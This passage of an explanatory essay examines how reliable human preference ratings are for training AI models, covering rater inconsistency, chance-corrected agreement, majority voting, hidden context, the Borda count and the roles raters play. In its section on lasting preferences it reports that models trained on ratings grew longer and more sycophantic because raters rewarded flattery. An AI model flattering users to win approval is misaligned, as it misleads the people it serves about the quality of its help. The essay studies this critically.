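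The table's two inconsistency figures for PRISM, 19.9% of pairs and 56.4% for the median rater, describe different sets of pairs, so they don't contradict each other. According to an earlier version of the table, only about 27% of raters had any inconsistent pair among the 683, so the median rater in that set had none. The 56.4% appears to come from a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs, described in an appendix, of which 54.9% were inconsistent.

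The appendix matches these pairs by prompt and doesn't mention matching the responses. PRISM participants began each conversation by scoring up to four models' responses to one prompt, which makes up to six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 pairs over 8,011 conversations. If the larger set consists mainly of such pairs, a 15-point gap usually means only that someone liked one response better than another, which is a distinction participants were supposed to make. The 56.4% figure would then not be evidence that the typical rater contradicts herself.

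The problem is milder in the smaller set, where 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses.

### The same request in different words

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 variants of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two variants of each. Two similar prompts may therefore have been written to differ in harm.

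The 673 pairs of ratings concern only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differed in substance. In one of these four, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps. In the appendix, the researchers count 106 ratings of these four pairs as consistent because the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as they expected. The overall count of 240 inconsistencies also includes these 106, because it covers differences in either direction.

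The other three pairs are better evidence, because in the researchers' view they differed only in wording.

| Subject of the prompts | Mean harm scores | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' education at the bank Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

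Across the three pairs, 16.7% of 281 ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage. The second asks for a plan to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown, which could sound like a reckless engineer's question. The group as a whole rated the first almost 15 points higher, so many people may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't, though that would not explain a drop from 100 to 0.

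The results for the prompts about app security are harder to explain away. More than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, but the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out, leaving the mean scores nearly equal. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs provide limited evidence of how wording affects ratings in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 people. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points when the wording changed.

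### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistencies are biased rather than random, which would mean that a developer couldn't remove the bias by collecting more ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm score was −0.65.

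For this analysis they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and computed an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for the same number of the rater's scores chosen at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts within a theme more alike than randomly selected prompts. Most raters' average ratios were below 1.

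Raters who score near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which could produce the correlation by itself. Dividing by the rater's own variance corrects for this when someone gives every prompt between 90 and 100, but not when someone gives 100 to everything in the alarming themes and low scores elsewhere, because that person's scores bunch together only within the themes.

Raters also get a worse ratio for noticing differences between prompts. Suppose a theme has five prompts about privacy, from hiding one's own phone number to tracking a former partner. One rater gives all five 100, so her variance is 0 and she counts as perfectly consistent. Another gives them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, so her variance is 1,170. If her scores for other prompts vary about as much, her ratio is 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences. She has looked at the prompts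 more closely than the first rater, but she seems less consistent and more lenient.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated how removing the most inconsistent raters would affect the majority's verdict. They repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. They report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure seems to combine the two counts, which total 28 prompts (18.7%).

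Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and two random groups of five people can easily split differently on those. Repeating the simulation with random halves of the raters would show how many verdicts change by chance.

### Position, time and the rating screen

People may also favour a response because of where it appears. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the software placed the four models at random, so each position should have won 25% of the time. The last position won 28.6%. GPT-4o showed a larger bias when Kirk and colleagues had it play each participant and rank the same conversations. It ranked the first conversation top 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%, so replacing inconsistent human raters with this model would have increased the position bias.

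Randomising positions stops a rater's habit of picking one side from favouring one model, though it doesn't remove the habit. Someone who always picks the response on the left will choose Model A half the time if it appears there half the time, so her ratings add noise to the comparison.

People can answer a narrower question more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two responses were. When they saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in the opposite order, their scores were highly stable. They also gave identical responses the top similarity score in 31 of 32 cases. But raters can judge similarity without deciding whether brevity matters more than warmth, so they may score it consistently and still waver about which response is better.

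There is less evidence about time pressure. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that hurried raters fall back on superficial features, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A test would need to give some raters one minute per comparison and others five, then have everyone repeat the comparisons a week later.

Observing what people do can't simply replace asking them what they prefer. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The top model by these measures matched the top model by the participant's stated preferences only about 30% to 39% of the time. But a person may write more to a model because it keeps misunderstanding her, so the mismatch doesn't show that her stated preference was false.

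### Picking A three times out of four

A defender of ratings can reply that inconsistency is normal in a weak preference. Suppose a woman would choose Response A 75% of the time if she could face the same choice repeatedly without remembering it. The Bradley-Terry formula gives probabilities, so it can represent this without difficulty:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10$$

A developer who discarded her ratings as inconsistent would lose the information that she leans towards A.

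A repeat test could easily miss this preference. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 comparisons per rater. With 20 comparisons like this one, she would repeat her choice 12 or 13 times on average and the coin-tosser 10 times, but either count often varies by two or three by chance. The test is therefore good at identifying people whose answers are mostly random, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a slight preference from none.

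How strongly people say they prefer a response may help show whether that preference is stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. When they had first called a response "slightly better", they often did not choose it again. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons in which one response was rated "much better". This makes the test cleaner but leaves out close calls, where a developer may most need to know what people want.

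The reply works best if the woman's 75% is a fact about her alone, but it may also depend on the rating task. Suppose she values both balance and candour when rating the answer about Kanye West. If balance comes to mind first three times out of four, she will approve of the answer three times out of four. A guideline that mentions evasive answers in its first line might reduce that to one time in four. Both percentages would be accurate for their own task, but the developer could not learn from either how she would weigh balance against candour after thinking about both.

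Richer statistical models could include terms for task wording or each rater's habits. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but reply that a non-attitude needs different treatment from a preference that depends on wording, because a non-attitude contains no preference to recover. They also argue that standard noise models handle the link between inconsistency and leniency badly. This second argument is weak if their inconsistency ratio produced the link.

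Testing for the problem need not cost much. In their example, a developer pays 50 cents each for 10,000 ratings and repeats 5% of them, which adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option and, for greetings such as "Hi there!", a choice between acceptable and unacceptable instead of a score such as 50 or 100.

### Consistent and ignorant

Some preferences in ratings do last. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the pooled PRISM ratings from 2023 and another that also adapted to each participant's own ratings. When the same people compared the models' first responses in 2025, without knowing which model was which, they chose the adapted model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, and the model without this training 22.0%. If the 2023 ratings had been only non-attitudes, training on them should not have produced models that these people preferred two years later.

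The participants also reread what they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This test is easy to pass, because people may readily endorse their own words, and a general wish for honest answers can last for years without settling which of two answers is more honest.

The lasting preferences included some that developers might not want to train on. Each additional 100 characters in a first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing it. The models trained on the ratings wrote longer responses, and another language model scored them half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. They gave even more credit for specific, tailored content, so they also rewarded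 something useful. But the experiment took less than an hour on average, and nobody found out whether the advice worked.

A rater can choose consistently out of ignorance. If she doesn't know that undercooked kidney beans are toxic, she may choose the dangerous chilli recipe today, next week and next year, whichever side of the screen it is on and however the developer words the question. She has a stable preference and may have made a valuation, but a mistaken one, and asking her again can't reveal the mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this general limitation when they call consistency necessary but not sufficient for validity.

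The claim that stability is necessary needs a qualification, because a rater's preference can change when she learns something new. Suppose the rater reads about the toxin in the beans on Wednesday and switches to the safe recipe on Thursday. A repeat test would count the switch as an inconsistency, and a developer who weighted raters by consistency would give her ratings less weight than those of a rater who never learned about the toxin.

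## Disagreement between raters and what averaging does

Developers combine ratings from many people partly in the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues say that one assumption behind RLHF is that combining conflicting answers recovers the true signal. This can work when raters make unrelated mistakes about the same question, but raters also disagree for other reasons, and they can be wrong even when they agree.

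### How often raters agree

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters in earlier work usually agreed 60% to 75% of the time. The InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6% of the time, near the top of that range. For *TaP*, three doctoral students compared answers to 300 Chinese prompts on university subjects, and each pair of students agreed 77% to 80% of the time.

Other recent studies found less agreement. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of models' emotional intelligence, had three people judge responses in the same conversations. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people compare 400 pairs of replies to someone with dementia.

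| What people compared | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on university subjects (Jin and colleagues) | 77% to 80% | – |
| Persuasive arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 0.12 |
| Emotional conversations (*AttuneBench*) | 49% to 63% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| Dementia care (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*) | – | 0.52 or 0.59, depending on the statistic |

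The tasks and statistics differ too much for these figures to show whether agreement has risen or fallen since 2022.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that raters would reach by chance, so it is lower than the raw figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater used each answer. One pair of raters in *AttuneBench* agreed 61.2% of the time. Chance would have produced about 51%, so their agreement was above chance by about 10 of a possible 49 points, which gives a kappa of 0.21. Another pair agreed 49.1% of the time, for a kappa of −0.02. That pair also differed most in age, sex and mental health history, but three raters are too few to show whether those differences affected agreement.

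The correction for chance agreement is large when one answer is much more common than the others. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed 92.6% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.067, because they labelled nearly everything "correct". Two experts who each use that label 96% of the time would agree on about 92% of items by chance (0.96² + 0.04²). These were not preference ratings, but careful raters can also get a low kappa when they check responses for safety and almost all the responses are safe.

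Developers can also raise agreement by discarding ratings, as NVIDIA did by keeping only the three closest ratings of each pair. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the same filter helped raise kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used all the ratings, including those NVIDIA had dropped, and found a kappa of 0.389 for agreement on which response was better and by how much.

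Wang and colleagues explain that wide disagreement suggests that a task is too subjective or that raters missed something important. But the filter can remove the one rater who noticed what the others missed. Suppose four people mark the attractive chilli recipe as "better", and a fifth, who knows about the toxin in kidney beans, marks it as "much worse". The filter keeps the three closest ratings, which all favour the dangerous recipe, so the cleaned dataset shows perfect agreement.

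### Why raters disagree

Two raters may disagree because one clicked without reading. They may also know different things, as with the beans, or picture different users, as with the nurse and the newborn's parent in the fever example. Or they may agree on all the facts but care about different things.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. They called a pair "diverging" if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They then read samples of these pairs and labelled what might have divided the raters, often giving more than one cause. The commonest were:

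| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made the better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word response and a 53-word one. In another, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model described itself as a server, and in the other it printed a server's command prompt and waited for input.

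Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Their method can't fully establish this, because they labelled differences between the responses without asking the raters for their reasons, and the responses can't reveal whether a rater clicked carelessly. If one rater wanted the short answer about necklaces and another clicked at random, their disagreement would still be labelled as one about length. The labels do show that raters usually had something reasonable to disagree about.

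Differences in values are easier to see when researchers write responses to reveal them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among a balanced response, a model's default answer, and responses that leaned towards opposite values, such as religious tradition or secular reason. Their choices varied widely within every country. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, may or may not want comfort that draws on faith.

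When 21 language models were given the same prompts, nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular reason and personal autonomy. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Telling a model to write four responses reflecting diverse values raised this to 60%. Raters who never see a traditional answer can't show a preference for it, so they may seem to agree because the answers they would have disagreed about are missing.

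A forced choice can also create disagreement between people who would accept either response. The question of when Malaysia became independent, for instance, can be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three people.

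Chua and colleagues take this to mean that several valid points of view coexist. But their participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that many at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The 65% does show that people often find more than one response acceptable, since it averages about two of the three responses per prompt. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that their answers reflected different points of view.

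### What averaging repairs

Suppose people score a response from 0 to 100. One can write the score that rater *i* gives as

$$y_i = v + b + e_i$$

where *v* is the response's true value, *b* is an error that all the raters share and *eᵢ* is the rater's own noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The average over *n* raters is *v* + *b* plus the average of the noise. If the raters' noise is independent and has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√*n*.

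Let the noise have a standard deviation of 20 points, and let everyone overrate the response by 8 because it is so nicely laid out:

| Raters | Standard error from noise | Shared error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 8 | 8.0 |

The first hundred raters remove more than half of the typical error. The next 9,900 remove almost none of it, but they make the result look more certain than it is. If the true value is 40, a hundred raters will probably give an average between 44 and 52, and ten thousand will give almost exactly 48, which is still 8 too high.

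If raters share an error that affects two responses equally, it doesn't change how the responses compare. The error distorts the comparison if it favours one kind of response, such as long or confident ones.

Most datasets have only one rating of each pair, so the averaging usually happens when the reward model fits one set of scores to many people's choices about similar responses. This is less straightforward than averaging several ratings of the same pair, but the reward model still learns an error that most raters share.

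A more varied group of raters can reduce the error that raters share. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue from the philosophy of science that people in different social positions notice different mistakes. For example, they cite primate research, which emphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field. In the formula above, if the attractive layout doesn't influence half the raters, the average error falls from 8 to 4.

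But scientists also read and answer one another's arguments, and González Barman and colleagues consider open discussion one way to make results more objective. Raters usually work alone, so a cook who knows how to cook kidney beans safely adds only one vote for the safe recipe. If the raters discussed their choices, she could persuade the others to change their votes.

### When a majority is right

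Averages of choices follow a similar rule, which the Marquis de Condorcet worked out for juries in 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each of 11 raters independently picks it with probability *p*. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

If 11 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 raters, this rises to about 98%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, as could happen when a wrong answer sounds better than the correct one, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 raters and about 2% with 101.

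The rate at which raters agree doesn't show whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time agree when both are right (36%) or both are wrong (16%), so they agree 52% of the time. Two raters who are each right 40% of the time also agree 52% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT raters would fit people who are right 84% of the time or people who are wrong 84% of the time. The first is much more plausible for most prompts, but for reasons other than the agreement rate.

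The calculation also holds only if raters make mistakes independently. Suppose the more polished answer is the correct one in 60% of pairs, and all 11 raters always choose it. Each rater is right 60% of the time, and so is the majority, no matter how many such raters the developer adds. These raters always agree, but their majority is right less often than the majority of 11 equally accurate independent raters, any two of whom agree only 52% of the time.

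The same caution applies to LLM judges. Six language models that rated the pairs in Jin and colleagues' test agreed with one another about 90% to 96% of the time, far more often than the students did. The models may have been more accurate than the students, or may have learned the same habits from similar training data.

### Hidden context

The jury calculation assumes that one answer is correct for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when that assumption is false. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or what question they were asked.

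In their example, a company trains a chatbot on feedback from students applying to college. Most come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. Suppose Response A leaves out the grant and Response B explains it. For 60% of students, A is better by 1 point because it is shorter. For the other 40%, it is worse by 5 points because they need the money. If everyone votes for the response that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores it about 0.41 higher. Its average advantage is

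$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

Every student in this example may have made a sound valuation. The votes would be the same if the poorer students lost only 0.1 points, but A would then be better on average, by 0.56. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The method does get the order right when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. That condition fails here because the grant matters far more to one group than to the other.

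An economist might object that one student's loss can't be measured against another's gain, so the −1.4 has no meaning. If so, we can't conclude from the votes that A is better overall either. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against always giving strong preferences more weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

They prove, too, that standard training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the order, a response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. This can give odd results. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

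- A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%.
- B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%.
- C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, for an average of 20%.

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, A would have won. *Aggregation*, a chapter of Stanford's textbook on learning from preferences, describes a similar link between the Borda count and DPO. It warns that a developer who samples some kinds of response more often than others changes the voting rule without meaning to.

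Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the 60% ranked C above B despite thinking B was better, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win. A contractor would rarely know enough to do this, but an organised group of voters might.

### Whether a pooled score is anyone's valuation

In the Pell Grant example, the reward model scores A slightly higher than B. If we read the difference in scores as how much better A is, it matches no student's view. Most students think A is a little better, and the rest think it is much worse.

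Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences don't form a consistent ranking. Each response wins half its comparisons, and the reward model gives all three the same score, though no rater thinks they are equally good. According to *Aggregation*, results like Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem show that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet every reasonable condition.

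An average can be useful even if it matches no individual case. A town can use an average of 1.8 children per family to plan schools, though no family has 1.8 children. Similarly, when raters judge the same thing for the same purpose and make independent mistakes, their average score may estimate a response's value better than any one rater's score.

A group can also make a valuation. A hospital committee might hear from a pharmacist, a nurse and a patient, and then adopt one drug for reasons that all its members have considered. Raters have not done this, since they never see the pooled score or each other's reasons. If anyone values the response the way the score suggests, it is the developer who decides to act on the score. A developer who hasn't asked why the raters disagreed may not have made a valuation either.

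### Keeping disagreement visible

Standard training hides these disagreements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Similarly, an LLM judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

The simplest remedy is to publish every rater's answers instead of one combined label, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends. Other researchers could then study who disagreed about what. But according to the paper, it is still hard to tell real differences of opinion from mistakes. Raters' written reasons help, and the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released includes them for 44% of its comparisons. It also includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people rated.

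A model can also learn to predict how raters will split. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes this for LLM judges. Siththaranjan and colleagues do it for reward models by replacing each response's single score with a range of possible scores. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Like Chloe with the landlord letters, each group had answered the question it was asked, but the combined data didn't record the question.

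The researchers then gave reward models pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into doing harm. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. For one version that gave each response a range of scores, the rate was 32.1% when the researchers compared average scores. It fell to 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of each range, because responses that were helpful but harmful had wide ranges. The model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard one.

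Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained similar models to recognise the pairs that divide people. Given one divisive pair and one on which raters agreed, their best model would pick out the divisive one about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They suggest removing divisive prompts from tests that use LLM judges. This would make the tests fairer to models that ask what the user meant, since responses that did this lost five times out of six in one set they examined. It would also remove the cases in which a well-informed minority had noticed something the majority missed.

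Another approach looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, fits a formula that *Aggregation* describes in roughly this form:

$$\text{rating} = \mu + \alpha_{\text{rater}} + \beta_{\text{note}} + p_{\text{rater}} \cdot q_{\text{note}} + \text{noise}$$

The term *α* allows for generous raters, and the product of *p* and *q* allows for people's tendency to approve of notes from their own political side. The remaining term, *β*, estimates the note's quality, and the site shows the note only if *β* is high enough. Applying the same method to chatbot ratings could keep a model from adopting the politics of its largest group of raters.

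None of these methods shows which side of a split is right. If 30% of raters reject the chilli recipe, then unlike a single score, a predicted split of 70 to 30 gives the developer a reason to investigate, but someone still has to find out about the beans. If no rater knows about the toxin, there is no split to publish or predict. The recipe would also do well under the Community Notes formula, because people on the left and the right would like it equally.

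## Three roles a rater can have

Ratings can be useful to a developer even if the raters have valued nothing themselves. A shop assistant who sorts returned shoes into "resell" and "discard" by the manager's rules does useful work, whatever she thinks of the shoes. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. In the evidence role, they inform the developer about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they decide how the model should behave, as representatives of the wider population.

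Coyne finds all three roles in published work on RLHF, but researchers seldom say which one their raters have. The role affects which raters a developer should hire, what to ask them and what to do when they disagree.

### Applying the developer's judgment

In extension, the developer does the valuing, and raters need to know what the developer wants. The developer should therefore choose people whose answers match its own and check them against answers it has written itself. When raters differ, it can treat the differences as noise and take the majority view. If it disagrees with a rating, it has no reason to keep that rating.

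In the case of InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and favoured applicants who agreed with them.

Raters in this role still need to understand the responses. Suppose the developer wants to penalise dangerous recipes but has never heard of the toxin in kidney beans. A rater who imitates the developer's likely reaction will approve the attractive chilli recipe, but one who knows about the toxin and applies the developer's aim will reject it. Coyne allows for such cases. If the developer wants raters to follow an independent standard, such as what is really harmful, it should choose people who understand that standard, even if they don't think like its staff.

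### Informing the developer

A rater who checks whether a dose of medicine is correct supplies evidence about a fact. She needs to know about doses, but she can leave the developer to judge how much an error matters. The developer should choose such raters for their knowledge, and can combine their answers by majority vote if each is usually right and they make mistakes independently.

Coyne considers agreement between raters a suitable check on factual ratings, because it suggests that they are following the same standard. But raters who share a mistake also agree. A better check would include some responses whose accuracy the developer already knows, for example from a laboratory test. Coyne associates answer keys with extension. This is right if the key records the developer's opinions, but a key based on laboratory results tests what the raters know.

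Raters can also supply evidence about opinions, such as whether people in Brazil would find a joke offensive. The people of Brazil are then the ones making the valuation, though their reaction may be only dislike. A few raters may be good at predicting what others think, but the usual method is to ask a representative sample. The people in the sample don't need special knowledge, since even an uninformed answer accurately records one person's opinion. The developer should not remove people for disagreeing, and it should keep the percentages, because a majority vote would record the joke as inoffensive even if 40% of people found it offensive.

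### Deciding for everyone

Raters who have authority give the developer a reason to act on their decision even if the developer thinks it is mistaken. A single contractor doesn't have this authority. Coyne suggests that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to accept their decisions. He compares this group to a "mini-legislature".

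One objection is that the developer hires the raters, writes the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then leave them to make decisions. This shows that a developer could give up some of its power. But a law often protects an agency's independence, and people who rate responses through an online platform have no similar protection.

The raters themselves do the valuing in this role, if anyone does. A vote counts whether or not the voter has thought about it, so a panel could have authority and still decide by what its members happen to like. A developer who wants good decisions as well as legitimate ones would have to inform the panel, as a court informs a jury. Coyne uses juries, an example from the philosopher David Estlund, to show how authority and evidence can go together. People have reason to accept a verdict both because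 the court chose the jurors at random and because juries tend to find the truth.

Panel members can disagree even when they all do their work well, so agreement between them doesn't measure quality. Majority rule is the usual way to combine their votes, but Coyne thinks it needs further moral argument. A minority that wins some votes has more reason to accept the results than one that always loses.

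### One padlock, four answers

Suppose a user asks a model how to open a padlock without the key, and the model explains. Dina, a locksmith, has to mark the response as harmful or not harmful. Her answer depends on what she thinks the developer is asking.

| What the developer wants to know | Dina's answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response break company policy? | Harmful | The policy forbids instructions for defeating locks |
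| Will it lead to more thefts? | Not harmful | The thieves she knows of cut padlocks off |
| Would most people object to it? | Harmful | She thinks her neighbours would be alarmed |
| Should the model be allowed to give it? | Not harmful | People lose their keys and need help |

All four answers are honest and could all be right, but Dina is not equally useful in each role. A trained moderator may know the policy better than she does. She is a good source on how thieves open padlocks, but a survey would be better than her guess about the neighbours. On a representative panel she would have one vote like everyone else, although she knows more than most about locks and earns money from people who have lost their keys.

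Suppose a hundred raters share all of Dina's beliefs, and the developer asks them only whether the response is harmful. If half answer according to the policy and half according to the likely effect on theft, 50 will mark it harmful and 50 not harmful. Two raters picked at random would agree only about half the time. The developer might conclude that people are divided about padlocks, even though these raters don't disagree.

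Coyne calls this problem fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why raters often agree so little. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't specify whether to go by company policy, their own judgment or community standards. A developer could test Coyne's explanation by giving some raters the general question and others one of the four specific questions. If Coyne is right, raters given the same specific question should agree more than those given the general one.

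A developer can also defeat its own purpose by how it selects raters. Suppose it wants to know what the public thinks of the padlock answer, and 30% of the public objects. If it removes half of the raters who object because they disagree with its staff, only about 18% of the remaining raters will object. The developer has chosen raters as if for extension but treated their answers as evidence about the public.

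Coyne finds milder conflicts of this kind in published work. Anthropic let its early raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but it also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which made their judgments less independent. OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers but also asked applicants how well they could identify speech sensitive for different groups. Coyne thinks this combines the extension and evidence roles inconsistently. But his own exception may cover this case, because researchers who want to avoid offending those groups have good reason to hire people who can recognise what would offend them.

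Coyne thinks the most serious mistake is to misdescribe the raters' role in public. If a company says that a panel of ordinary people approved its rules about padlocks, readers will hold the panel partly responsible for the consequences of those rules. That would be wrong if the company had dismissed the members who objected.

Coyne recommends dividing the work by question. A developer can decide for itself whether its model should sound excited or neutral, because this is a matter of style and the model is its product. It should ask knowledgeable people about doses, survey a community about what is offensive, and let a representative panel decide whether the model should take a position on a political controversy. When the results conflict, someone must still decide how much each one counts. Coyne says developers can again ask whether to settle such conflicts by extension, evidence or authority.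 The developer makes that decision itself unless it hands it to someone else.

### Preferences as evidence of what is good for someone

Developers often want to know what would be good for the people who use a model. Economists face a similar problem when they judge a policy by what people would pay for it. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that a person's good consists in getting what they prefer. People care about things other than their own interests, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But the two argue that preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

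A contractor who compares two answers about Belgian divorce law has no personal stake in the divorce, so her preference is not this kind of evidence about anybody's good. If she practises family law, her expertise may still make her rating good evidence of what would help the user. A ChatGPT user who rates an answer to his own question is usually concerned with his own interests, but he may judge them badly, as Lonnie would if he approved of the milk.

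In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) objects that more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence available. Researchers can do some of this work for ratings. In their shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues compared people's immediate ratings with the true value of their decisions.

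Liang and colleagues could make this comparison because they had a separate measure of benefit, which was whether the product met the shopper's requirement. For advice about whether to leave a marriage, it would be much harder to find a measure that didn't assume some view of what makes a life go well.

### What alignment papers mean by values

Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers to find out what researchers mean by values. They began with four influential papers, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations and kept 94 that dealt with values in more than a cursory way. Five researchers coded the papers, with two answering a set of questions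 about each one.

By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, and 82% use preferences as a proxy for values. Only 9% treat principles as the basis of values, and 91% don't refer to a specific group whose values a model should follow.

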